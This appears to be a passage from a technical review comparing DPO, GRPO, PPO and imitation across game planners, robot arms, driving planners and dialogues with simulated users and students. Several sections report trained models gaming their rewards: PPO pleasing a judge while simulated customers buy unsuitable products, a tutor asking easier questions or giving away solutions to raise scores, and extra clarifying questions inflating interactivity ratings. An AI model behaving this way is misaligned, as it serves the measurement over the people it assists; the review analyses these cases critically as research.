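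The reward for a plan is the agent's success rate over repeated runs, which averages out some of the game's randomness. It also depends on the agent's skill, since a sound plan scores badly if the agent hasn't yet learned one of its steps. Volovikova and colleagues accept this because it leads the planner to favour plans that the agent can learn from early on.

They normally train the planner with DPO on pairs of higher-scoring and lower-scoring plans. In one experiment they used GRPO instead:

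| Training of the planner | Success rate on validation instructions | Unsolved instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 234 |
| GRPO | 0.18 | 175 |
| DPO | 0.21 | 166 |

The gap between DPO and GRPO is too small to rank them. The paper gives no spread for these figures, but elsewhere it reports SuperIgor's success on simple tasks as 0.44 ± 0.02. If training runs here vary by that much, two runs of the same method would differ by 0.03 or more about 30% of the time. The gain over the untrained planner is much larger. GRPO achieved 70% of DPO's improvement in success rate and 87% of its reduction in unsolved instructions.

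Volovikova and colleagues suggest that GRPO did worse because rewards vary greatly in size between instructions, while DPO needs only a ranking. Standard GRPO shouldn't have this problem, because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. The explanation could still hold if their version mixed instructions within a group or didn't divide by the standard deviation, but the paper doesn't list GRPO's settings. Without those settings, we also can't tell whether DPO and GRPO used the same number of plans or the same amount of computation.

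The same paper contains a better-matched comparison between DPO and filtering, which discards bad plans. Each version trained the agent for 5 billion game steps. On the training instructions, success was 0.30 with neither method, 0.34 with filtering and 0.36 with DPO. On new combinations of goals, it was 0.11, 0.10 and 0.17 respectively. Filtering changes which plans the agent practises but doesn't train the planner, so the planner's plans for new instructions don't improve. The paper reports no run that fine-tuned the planner on the best plans, which would have tested best-response SFT. The comparison also matched only the game steps. The DPO version used about 32 GPU-hours for work on the language model, on top of 120 for the agent.

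### Failed attempts paired with expert ones

Before GRPO came into wide use, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, compared contrastive training with imitation and PPO. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three text-based environments: WebShop, where an agent looks for products in an online shop; ScienceWorld, where it carries out science experiments; and ALFWorld, where it does household tasks.

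Song and colleagues' method, ETO, starts with a model trained to imitate expert solutions. The model attempts each training task once, and ETO pairs the attempt with the expert's solution to the same task. It treats the one with the higher reward as the chosen response, drops ties and trains the model on the remaining pairs with DPO. The researchers ran this cycle of attempts and DPO training twice in WebShop and ScienceWorld and once in ALFWorld. The table shows the average reward on test tasks, multiplied by 100.

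| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, new variations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating experts | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitating experts and own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Adding the agent's own successes to the expert data helped a little, and contrasting its failures with the expert solutions, as ETO does, helped more. ETO beat both kinds of imitation by 2.2 to 10.7 points. Some of these leads reflect only a few tasks, since 5.7 points on ALFWorld's 140 familiar tasks equal eight tasks.

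ETO's success is surprising given the programming experiments of Cai and colleagues, in which a student model got worse when DPO contrasted a teacher's programs with the student's own failures. This may be because the agent in ETO had already imitated the expert's solutions to the same tasks before DPO began, whereas Cai and colleagues ran DPO on problems that the student had not seen during imitation. The two solutions in each ETO pair therefore probably differed less in style and more in what went wrong.

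On ALFWorld, the PPO agent began at 60.0 and ended at 22.1. This looks more like a failed training run than the limit of the method, so it is weak evidence about policy gradients in general. Song and colleagues attribute the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, especially when the only reward is success or failure at the end. In later robot experiments, PPO did well with rewards that were nearly as sparse.

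### Robot arms

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, found that PPO beat both GRPO and DPO at controlling a simulated robot arm. They trained OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model. This is a language model that takes a camera image and an instruction and writes tokens that stand for movements. In the ManiSkill simulator, the arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. They ran each method with two random seeds and reported the results as learning curves, in which PPO improved steadily while GRPO and DPO struggled to learn the task.

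Liu and colleagues suspect that GRPO's advantages become unstable because each movement changes the scene that the robot faces next. PPO's second network predicts the remaining reward from the current image, so PPO has a separate baseline for every moment. If the arm grasps an object well and then drops it, PPO can encourage the grasp and discourage the drop, while standard GRPO gives both the same advantage.

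GRPO also needs a group of responses to the same prompt, and it isn't obvious what counts as the same prompt for a robot. In one version, Liu and colleagues grouped attempts that began with different layouts, so an attempt could score above average just because the object was in an easy place. In another, every attempt in a group began with the same layout, but GRPO still did worse than PPO, so unfair comparisons between layouts can't fully explain its weaker results.

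The advantage calculation may have made the results worse. One formula normalises only the nonzero rewards. An attempt that never touches the object then has an advantage of zero, while an attempt that picks it up but fails to place it has a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group succeeds. The policy therefore learns to avoid partial success more than complete failure. A second formula includes the zeros and avoids this problem, but it also performed worse than PPO.

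Liu and colleagues suggest two causes for DPO's poor results. Sparse rewards make it hard to tell which of two attempts is better, and as the policy learns, its behavior drifts away from the offline data. The second cause fits the large gains from fresh data in language tasks. The way the preference pairs were built may be a third cause. Liu and colleagues say that two attempts from the same starting point are hard to obtain, so they inferred preferences from the rewards of whole attempts. If the attempts in a pair began with different layouts, the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ no longer cancels, and DPO may favor an attempt because its layout was easier. A fairer test of DPO is possible, since a simulator can restart from the same layout, as it did for one version of GRPO.

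The paper also compares PPO with SFT, but the SFT model imitated 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program instead of its own best attempts. SFT succeeded 78.1% of the time under training conditions and 45.3% with unfamiliar objects, compared with 93.8% and 71.4% for PPO. SFT's performance levelled off at about 16,000 demonstrations. Liu and colleagues observed that the PPO model could recover from a failed grasp, while the SFT model carried on as if the grasp had worked, probably because the demonstrations contain no such failures. A model that imitated its own successful attempts would train on some recoveries, so best-response SFT might do better than these figures suggest.

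Later experiments with another model show that GRPO can learn this kind of task. In *D-VLA*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, on a similar ManiSkill task. They were mainly studying training software, so they ran PPO and GRPO in their own system, D-VLA, and in two older ones. All runs started from the same fine-tuned model and lasted 300 iterations with 384 simulated environments, and GRPO used groups of eight. The table shows the success rate during training, averaged over the last 50 steps.

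| Training software | GRPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLinf | 58.8% | 73.7% | 14.8 points |
| RL-VLA³ | 63.8% | 80.0% | 16.2 points |
| D-VLA | 78.7% | 86.3% | 7.7 points |

PPO led in all three systems, which makes the ranking more credible than a single pair of runs would. The size of the lead is uncertain. Moving GRPO from RLinf to D-VLA raised its success rate by almost 20 points, more than PPO's lead in any system, even though Guo and colleagues kept each method's settings the same. The spread they report measures variation over the last 50 steps of training, not between repeated runs. They also switched off separate evaluation, so the figures don't show how well either policy handles new objects or layouts.

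PPO made two passes over each batch of data and GRPO made one. This difference probably didn't cause the gap, because Liu and colleagues found that extra passes didn't help PPO. GRPO was faster in D-VLA, processing 307 environment steps per second to PPO's 184, so it would compare better with PPO after equal training time than after 300 iterations.

Together, the two projects favor PPO when the policy must make many decisions before the outcome is known. In the runs by Guo and colleagues, an attempt lasts up to 80 steps, in 16 blocks of five movements. PPO's lead over GRPO may not carry over to a language model that writes one response for a simulator to score, because nothing in the environment changes until the response is complete.

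### Rejecting plans that look human

In driving, a simulator can score a whole planned path at once. The planners in these experiments are not language models, but DPO and GRPO can train them because they also assign probabilities to possible outputs. Most of the results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic. The planner sees the camera and laser-scanner data and proposes a path for the next four seconds. The simulator moves the car along that path, while the other road users do not react to it, and then calculates

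$$\text{score}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. The score multiplies these two by a fraction that combines progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), so a zero for NC or DAC makes the whole score zero.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, trained a planner that chooses among 8,192 fixed paths. With so few possible outputs, they could score all of them and calculate an ideal distribution exactly, as in the example of the four farewell-speech responses. Their target gives each path a probability proportional to

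$$(\text{similarity to the human's path})^{0.1}\times\text{score}$$

This distribution has the same form as the optimum that DPO aims for, with similarity to the human's path in place of the reference model and the logarithm of the score as the reward. In the first stage of training, the planner imitates the whole distribution. This is a graded version of best-response SFT that uses every candidate. The planner reached an average NAVSIM score of 88.8 out of 100, compared with 82.5 when it imitated only the human's path.

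In the second stage, Shang and colleagues sampled 1,024 paths from the planner and trained it with DPO. The chosen path was always the one with the highest target probability. They tried three ways to select the rejected path. In the simplest, best-worst pairing, they used the path with the lowest target probability. In the other two, they used only paths with a score below 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and took either the one closest to the chosen path or the one closest to the human's path.

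| Rejected path | Overall score | No collisions | Drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 88.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 84.0 |
| Lowest target probability | 89.3 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 83.5 |
| Unsafe, closest to the chosen path | 89.7 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 84.3 |
| Unsafe, closest to the human's path | 90.0 | 98.5 | 98.1 | 84.3 |

Best-worst pairs gave a gain of 0.5 points and the best alternative gave 1.2, a difference of 0.7 that the paper's text mistakenly gives as 1.2. Best-worst pairs improved collision avoidance almost as much as the best alternative did, but they did little to keep the car on the road and slightly reduced progress.

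The lowest-ranked of 1,024 paths is usually both dangerous and unlike anything a person would do. The planner can learn to avoid such a path without learning much about the mistakes it is likely to make. It learns more from a path that nearly matches the human's but leaves the road on a bend. Xiao and colleagues similarly found that the worst of several hundred language-model responses made a poor rejected response. They used only the scores to choose a better one, while Shang and colleagues also used the shape of the path. A language-model developer could adapt the second approach by rejecting a low-scoring response that closely resembles the chosen one.

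These gains are small, and Shang and colleagues don't report repeated runs. The DPO stage also added 10 epochs of training, during which they kept the first stage's imitation loss and added a KL penalty. Their ablation doesn't include a version that continued the first stage for 10 more epochs, so part of the improvement over 88.8 might come from longer training. The comparison among the three rejected paths doesn't have this weakness, because all three versions went through the second stage.

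### DPO and GRPO planners on NAVSIM

NAVSIM makes it tempting to compare DPO with GRPO across papers, since all planners face the same test. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, list the results of several planners before and after such training:

| Planner | Method | Score before | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDPO | DPO | 88.8 | 90.0 | 1.2 |
| ReCogDrive | GRPO | 86.8 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
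| Transfuser | GRPO | 84.0 | 87.9 | 3.9 |

DPO has the highest final score and GRPO has the larger gains, but these results are weak evidence about the learning signals because the three planners have different designs and starting points. DriveDPO had learned from the simulator's scores before DPO began, while Lian and colleagues classify the starting versions of the other two as pure imitation. Measured from the version trained only to imitate human paths, DriveDPO's gain is 7.5 points instead of 1.2, but most of that came from the first training stage, before DPO.

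Stronger planners also have less room to improve. Lian and colleagues added a component trained with GRPO to existing planners, and it raised Transfuser's score by 5.7 points from 84.0 but DiffusionDrive's by only 3.1 from 88.1. DriveDPO started from 88.8, so its small gain is about what one would expect whichever training signal it used.

AutoVLA had the largest gain in the list, rising from 80.5 to 92.1 with GRPO, but this gain is also the least comparable. The trained version proposed six paths and kept the best, while the starting version was scored without such selection. Choosing among several paths can raise the score without any change in training.

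The component that Lian and colleagues built provides new evidence on group size. It starts from a known path and branches into alternatives, such as moving left or slowing down. The final planner scored 89.1 with groups of 5 paths, 89.3 with 9 and 93.3 with 15. In *It Takes Two*, by contrast, GRPO did as well with two responses as with sixteen, but the extra responses were further random samples from the same policy. Enlarging the group of paths adds different driving intentions, so it increases variety as well as making the average less noisy. All the planner's scores also reflect a final choice among six paths, and a more varied set gives the planner more distinct options to choose from.

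### A planner that collapsed under DPO

Shang and colleagues kept an imitation loss throughout DPO. Another driving project, *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026), shows what can happen without one. It trained a diffusion planner, which refines random noise into a path. In each preference pair, the chosen path was a recorded human drive, and the rejected path came from a version of the planner and broke at least one rule. The rules cover hard safety limits, careful driving and comfort. A program checks them on the planned path without simulating how traffic would respond, so it is closer to a verifier than to a driving simulator.

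The loss mixes DPO with imitation of the human path:

$$L=(1-w)\,L_{\text{DPO}}+w\,L_{\text{imitation}}$$

With $w=0$, the planner broke rules in all three categories in each of 500 test scenes. Its average planned speed was 46.6 metres per second (about 168 kilometres per hour), compared with 4 metres per second for the original planner. The collapse recurred with every random seed Li and colleagues tried. DPO's loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less likely, and this collapse is an extreme case of that.

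A small amount of imitation ($w=0.1$) prevented the collapse, but 53.3% of the planner's paths broke a comfort rule. With $w$ at 0.5 or more, between 0% and 13% of paths did, depending on the other settings.

| Planner | Broke a hard safety rule | Broke a comfort rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.8% |
| DPO with imitation, best version | 0% | 0% |
| DPO with imitation, $w=0.9$ | 0% | 3.8% |
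| Trained directly on a reward | 0% | 80% to 88% |
| DPO alone | 100% | 100% |

The best version used $w=0.5$ and a technique that favours solutions where small parameter changes have little effect. It was only slightly more comfortable than the original planner, and several other mixtures were less comfortable than the original. The careful-driving rules hardly distinguish the planners, since the original broke at least one rule in 97.2% of scenes and the best version did in all of them. The final comparison also leaves out a planner that only imitated the human paths, so it can't show that DPO added anything beyond imitation.

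A low violation rate is also weak evidence of good driving. In one test on a real road, a car running a different version of the planner crept forward 72 metres and stopped, without breaking any rules. A human driver on the same course broke comfort rules 37.7% of the time.

For the planners trained directly on a reward, Li and colleagues backpropagated the reward gradient through all the steps that turn noise into a path, rather than using GRPO. Most of the damage came from changes to one layer of the network, and switching off those changes reduced comfort violations in one planner from 81.4% to 7.4%. These planners' high violation rates therefore reflect this way of training a diffusion planner and are weak evidence about group-based policy gradients.

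The choice of rejected paths mattered here too. Comfort violations were 3.3% when the rejected paths came from one version of the planner and 40% when they came from another. Li and colleagues report that comfort results varied by up to 30 percentage points between seeds, so part of this difference may be due to chance.

SuperIgor's planner, a language model, also did badly under DPO without enough imitation. When Volovikova and colleagues skipped the initial round of SFT on sample plans, the agent's success on simple tasks fell from 0.25 in the first training cycle to 0.13 in the second. When they included that round, it rose from 0.35 to 0.45. Their DPO loss, as written in the paper, has no reference model to restrain the planner.

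## Experiments with simulated users and students

When a language model plays the user or student, researchers can reward a reply based on how the conversation turns out. Most of the experiments below compare DPO with either imitation or PPO, and only a few include GRPO.

### How a conversation becomes a reward

In response A to the farewell-speech request, the assistant asks how formal the occasion is. To score this response, a program passes the question to the simulated user, returns the user's answer to the assistant and continues the conversation for a few turns. It scores the whole conversation, then goes back to the point just after A and repeats. If three continuations score 1.3, 0.6 and 1.1, the reward for A is their average, 1.0. The program scores responses B, C and D the same way, with separate continuations for each.

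The average estimates an expected score. With $h$ for the conversation so far and $y$ for the reply,

$$\text{reward}(y\mid h)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\;R(h,\,y,\,\text{future})$$

In CollabLLM, Wu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the simulated user and average three continuations of up to two turns. Their score for a conversation is

$$R=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},\,1)+\text{judge's rating}$$

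For task success, a program extracts the final product and compares it with a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The judge, another language model, rates qualities such as interactivity from 0 to 1. For mathematics and programming, the penalty per token, $\lambda$, is 0.0005, so the total penalty is 0.1 for 200 tokens and reaches its limit at 2,000. The average mathematics conversation was longer than 2,000 tokens in every version tested, so the penalty may no longer have favoured shorter replies late in a conversation.

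The simulated user has access to the goal but is prompted to make vague requests at first, so the assistant can benefit from asking questions.

### CollabLLM's four training methods

To build the offline data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn and ranked them by reward. They paired a higher-ranked reply, labelled "chosen", with a lower-ranked one, labelled "rejected". They then added the chosen reply and the simulated user's answer to the conversation before moving to the next turn. This produced 500 conversations per task, with about five turns each. On average, chosen replies scored higher than rejected ones by 0.07 in document writing, 0.29 in programming and 0.32 in mathematics.

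Both SFT and offline DPO started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. SFT imitated the chosen replies, while offline DPO trained on pairs of chosen and rejected replies. This is close to a direct comparison of best-response SFT with DPO, except that a stronger model wrote the replies. PPO then trained the SFT model further, and online DPO trained the offline DPO model further, each using its own simulated conversations.

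BLEU, the measure for documents, counts the short word sequences a text shares with the target article. A judge model also rated interactivity, which the table shows on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Documents, BLEU | Programs that pass | Maths accuracy | Interactivity, documents | Interactivity, programs | Interactivity, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46.0 | 22.0 | 44.0 |
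| Starting model told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62.0 | 33.7 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 68.0 | 42.0 | 58.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 82.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78.0 | 40.7 | 52.0 |

Offline DPO did slightly better than SFT on all three tasks. Its lead was about four problems out of 600 on the programming test set and about four out of 200 on the mathematics test set. DPO also trained for eight epochs and SFT for three. The results fit the idea that a rejected reply adds useful information, but they would be weak evidence on their own.

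PPO did best on documents and programs, and online DPO did best in mathematics. Because the two started from different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Online training improved DPO by 0.4 to 1.0 points on each task, much less than the gains Lanchantin and colleagues found from fresh data. Here too, the gain reflects both fresh data and additional training.

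The gains in interactivity are larger, but the training reward included a similar rating, which a model can raise by asking more questions whether or not it needs the answers. Wu and colleagues tested the online DPO model from the programming task on ambiguous and clear questions. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the starting model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Training made the model ask more often in both cases, but the increase was larger when the question was ambiguous.

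In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The study compared CollabLLM only with the untrained model and the same model instructed to ask questions, so the results don't show which training method to use.

### Imitation and contrast on the same conversations

*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with DPO on conversations that the policy itself had produced. In the main task, an assistant writes a Python function with a simulated colleague, who can see a reference program and answers questions about it. The assistant has up to ten rounds. Its function succeeds if it passes all ten hidden tests, and the reward comes only at the end.

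An 8-billion-parameter Llama model took part in 15,000 of these conversations before training. In what the paper calls rejection fine-tuning, the model imitated the successful ones. Multi-turn DPO paired a conversation with a higher reward against one with a lower reward on the same task. The log-ratio for a conversation is the sum of the log-ratios for the assistant's replies:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{conversation})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{conversation})}=\sum_k \log\frac{\pi(y_k\mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid h_k)}$$

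The simulated colleague's words have the same probability in the numerator and denominator of DPO's probability ratios, so they cancel. DPO therefore raises the probability of every reply in the chosen conversation and lowers the probability of every reply in the rejected one, including any good questions.

The untrained model succeeded on 22.4% of 1,000 test tasks. Imitation raised this to 28.2% and DPO to 34.4%. In a second task, the assistant designed a web page, which was compared with GPT-4o's page. The untrained model's page was closer to the target in 33.8% of comparisons, the imitation model's in 38.6% and the DPO model's in 42.8%.

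Zhou and colleagues observed that imitation often led the model to memorise solutions to the training tasks instead of learning a strategy for new ones. They credit the rejected conversations with reducing this problem. A second experiment, in which they trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the 8-billion-parameter model's programming conversations, gives some support to the view that contrast helps. Imitation lowered the larger model's success rate from 35.0% to 31.9%, while DPO raised it to 41.8%. The weaker model had written both conversations in every pair, and much of its style therefore probably cancelled out when DPO compared them. Imitation trained the larger model to copy that style along with whatever had made the conversation succeed.

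### Separating contrast from finer credit

The method in *SWEET-RL* scores each reply instead of giving one reward to the whole conversation. In the first stage, Zhou and colleagues train a critic, a language model that sees the reference program as well as the conversation. The critic learns to score replies so that the total for a successful conversation is higher than the total for a failed one. In the second stage, which needs no further simulation, the policy writes 16 candidate replies at each turn, and the critic ranks them. DPO then takes a random reply from the top half as chosen and a random one from the bottom half as rejected.

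The method raised success on the programming task to 40.4%, six points above DPO applied to whole conversations. However, its critic had access to the reference program, which the other methods lacked. When Zhou and colleagues withheld the program from the critic, success fell to 31.2%.

| | One reward per conversation | One score per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28.2% | not tested |
| DPO | 34.4% | 40.4% with the reference program, 31.2% without it |

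In the left column, adding rejected conversations without changing how the method assigns credit raised the score by 6.2 points. The bottom row shows that crediting replies individually helps only if their scores are good enough. With a less informed critic, DPO did worse than when it treated every reply in a conversation alike. Both versions of the critic ranked fresh replies from the policy, so fresh replies alone don't explain the six-point gain.

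The missing experiment would train a model to imitate the replies that the critic ranks highest. CollabLLM includes a similar comparison, since its SFT and offline DPO both use a reward for each reply, and DPO's lead was small. Contrasting better replies with worse ones may therefore matter less when the good replies can be identified, because imitation then no longer copies the weak replies in a successful conversation. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. In particular, CollabLLM's SFT model learned from GPT-4o, while the imitation model in *SWEET-RL* learned from its own replies.

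Assigning credit to individual turns can also help group-based policy gradients. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the final reward among the assistant's turns. An additional model learns from the outcomes how much each turn contributed. If a conversation earns 0.8 and the weights for its three turns are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the turns receive 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16. GRPO then compares each turn's reward with the rewards for the same turn in the group's other conversations.

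Wang and colleagues tested turn-level rewards on mathematics tutoring, document writing and medical consultations, with a 14-billion-parameter model as the simulated person. These rewards gave better results than a single shared reward with PPO, GRPO and RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others. All three methods already lower the probability of poor responses, so the improvement came from assigning credit to each turn. The comparison between turns is still imperfect because the conversations in a group have different histories after the first exchange. A third turn may receive a low reward because the second went badly.

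*SocialRL* (2026) describes a related disadvantage of GRPO in long social dialogues. The group's average reward may not match the reward expected from the current point in a conversation, and this mismatch adds variance that accumulates over the turns. Liu and colleagues suspected a similar problem when GRPO did worse than PPO with a robot arm.

### Advice scored after its consequences

In the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, the timing of the rating mattered more than the training method. The simulated customer can't see the products' features, and a judge compares two interactions either immediately or after learning more about the outcome.

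Real benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and -1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. If the purchase has the feature, the benefit is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so its maximum is 1. The table shows average benefit and satisfaction for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with satisfaction on a scale from -1 to 1.

| Method and time of judgment | Satisfaction | Real benefit |
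|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate | 0.95 | -0.51 |
| PPO, immediate | 0.97 | -0.71 |
| DPO, after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative value, so an average of -0.51 means that at least 51% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked what they needed. With PPO, at least 71% did. These customers were nevertheless almost perfectly satisfied at the time.

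Judging after the outcome raised real benefit by 0.69 with DPO and by 0.89 with PPO. PPO's real benefit was 0.20 lower than DPO's with immediate judgments, a statistically significant difference, and the same with later ones. A likely reason for PPO's worse result is that it kept generating new advice and found more ways to please the judge, which is an advantage only if pleasing the judge also helps the customer. PPO also relied on a reward model fitted to the judge's comparisons, which may have added errors.

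Liang and colleagues also tested two DPO-trained versions of Llama 3 with 200 people, one trained on immediate judgments and the other on later ones. Participants gave similar satisfaction ratings right after the conversation, 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-judgment version and 3.69 for the later-judgment version. Once they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. Real benefit was -0.16 for the first version and 0.43 for the second, and 64% and 23% of participants regretted their decision. These results support judging later, at least for DPO. Neither the simulated nor the human experiment included best-response SFT or GRPO.

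### Tutors trained on simulated students

*Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler simulated student. This model reads a mathematics tutoring conversation and predicts the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, without writing the answer. The score for a tutor's message is the average of this probability and GPT-4o's rating of the message's teaching quality.

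Candidate messages came from human tutors, GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models. Scarlatos and colleagues paired two candidates whenever their scores differed by more than 0.1, which gave 9,662 training pairs. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate GPT-4o's messages and then applied DPO.

| Tutor | Predicted chance of a correct answer | Teaching quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
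| Starting model | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| SFT on human tutors' messages | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| SFT on GPT-4o's messages | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |

DPO's large lead over both SFT models is weak evidence that learning from rejected messages helps, because neither SFT model imitated the highest-scoring messages. One imitated human tutors regardless of score, and the other imitated GPT-4o. GPT-4o's messages usually rated well for teaching, but the human tutors' messages were often better at drawing out a correct answer. The existing data could have been used to train an SFT model on the best candidate for each turn, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the scores and how much from the rejected messages.

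The DPO tutor raised the prediction mainly by asking easier questions. In one conversation about the profit from selling strawberries, GPT-4o worked out half the solution and asked for the total. The DPO tutor asked only for the cost of half a dozen, adding "how much is $50 divided by 2?" Smaller steps can be good teaching, but they make a correct next answer more likely even if the student hasn't learned more.

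Two student volunteers compared messages at 50 points in tutoring conversations. They ranked messages from the DPO-trained model as more likely to lead to a correct answer than those from GPT-4o or human tutors, but their rankings hardly agreed, with a correlation of 0.06.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor with GRPO and compared it with SFT and DPO tutors. For each mathematics problem, their 7-billion-parameter tutor held eight complete conversations with a simulated student. After each conversation, the student attempted the problem several times. The reward was the share of correct attempts, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if a judge found that the tutor gave away the solution or taught badly. Each conversation had one reward, and all the tutor's messages in it received the same advantage.

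| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate, points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| SFT | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Multi-turn DPO | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| GRPO, $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| GRPO, $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| GRPO, $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, GRPO mostly learned to tell students the solution. At all five penalties from 0.5 to 1.5, it helped students more than DPO did and gave away fewer solutions. The results didn't change smoothly with the penalty. The rise was 24.7 points at a penalty of 1.0 and 29.1 at 1.25, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. GRPO's lead over DPO at the penalties in the table is only somewhat larger than that, at 5 to 9 points.

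Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues stress that their tutor learns from conversations held by its current version, while DPO approaches use static data. With old conversations, the policy learns not only from an earlier model's replies but also to respond to histories that model produced, which the policy may never reach itself. Because the tutor's training differs from DPO in both the freshness of the conversations and the learning signal, the comparison doesn't show whether online DPO would have done as well.

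### Film recommendations

In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recommend films with SFT and with DPO, using three rewards. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user, based on a real conversation about films. At each turn, the assistant wrote two replies, and a simulation continued the conversation from both, for up to five turns in total.

The first reward followed CollabLLM and combined scores for recommending the right film, interactivity and brevity. The other two rewards measured how much the assistant's uncertainty fell, either after the user's next message or by the end of the conversation. Bai and colleagues measured this uncertainty by asking the assistant five times for a list of five films and calculating the entropy of the titles. The entropy is 2.3 bits if all five lists contain the same films and 4.6 bits if no film appears twice.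 These two rewards also give more weight to films near the top of a list, and they can be calculated without knowing which film the user would like.

DPO treated the higher-reward reply as the chosen one, while SFT trained the model to imitate the highest-reward conversations from the same pool. The table shows how often the assistant recommended the right film in a simulated conversation, averaged over three runs on two datasets.

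| Reward | INSPIRED, SFT | INSPIRED, DPO | ReDial, SFT | ReDial, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right film, interactivity and brevity | 25.3% | 26.6% | 28.7% | 30.0% |
| Less uncertainty after one turn | 26.6% | 27.9% | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Less uncertainty by the end | 26.9% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 32.8% |

DPO led in all six comparisons. The leads on INSPIRED mean little because its test set has only 99 conversations, so one conversation changes the result by about one percentage point. ReDial's test set has 1,036 conversations, and DPO led there by 1.3, 2.7 and 3.5 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 points or less.

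Within each method, all three rewards used the same data, but SFT and DPO used different data. SFT kept only the best conversations in the whole pool, which could favour easy users. DPO compared two replies to the same user at the same point. Its lead over SFT could come from the rejected replies or from the wider range of conversations. Fine-tuning on the better reply in every pair would have separated the two explanations.

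DPO's advantage was also specific to conversation. When Bai and colleagues gave the models part of a real conversation and asked for five films, DPO and SFT performed about equally. With the reward for lower uncertainty at the end of the conversation, SFT was slightly ahead on both datasets.

### Training the simulated student itself

In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), the policy being trained is the simulated student, not a tutor. The goal is a student that keeps a misconception until a teacher addresses it. For example, a student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and the denominators should change the answer after an explanation of common denominators, but not after a remark about multiplication or a bare "That's not correct."

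Do and colleagues measure this by comparing how often the student switches to the correct answer after different kinds of feedback:

$$\text{score}=F_T-\tfrac{1}{2}(F_M+F_G)$$

$F_T$ is the rate after feedback that targets the misconception, $F_M$ the rate after feedback about a different misconception, and $F_G$ the rate after a generic message that the answer is wrong. Before training, all seven models tested scored close to zero. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model switched more than 90% of the time after every kind of feedback.

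For SFT, GPT-4o-mini wrote suitable student responses, and a judge removed those that didn't fit the feedback. Fine-tuning on the rest raised the Qwen model's score by 0.555 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 0.447 on one set of problems. On a second set, which divided misconceptions more finely, the gains were 0.250 and 0.090, respectively. DPO and GRPO each started from the SFT model. DPO generally made little difference, while GRPO gave the highest score in three of the four combinations of model and problem set.

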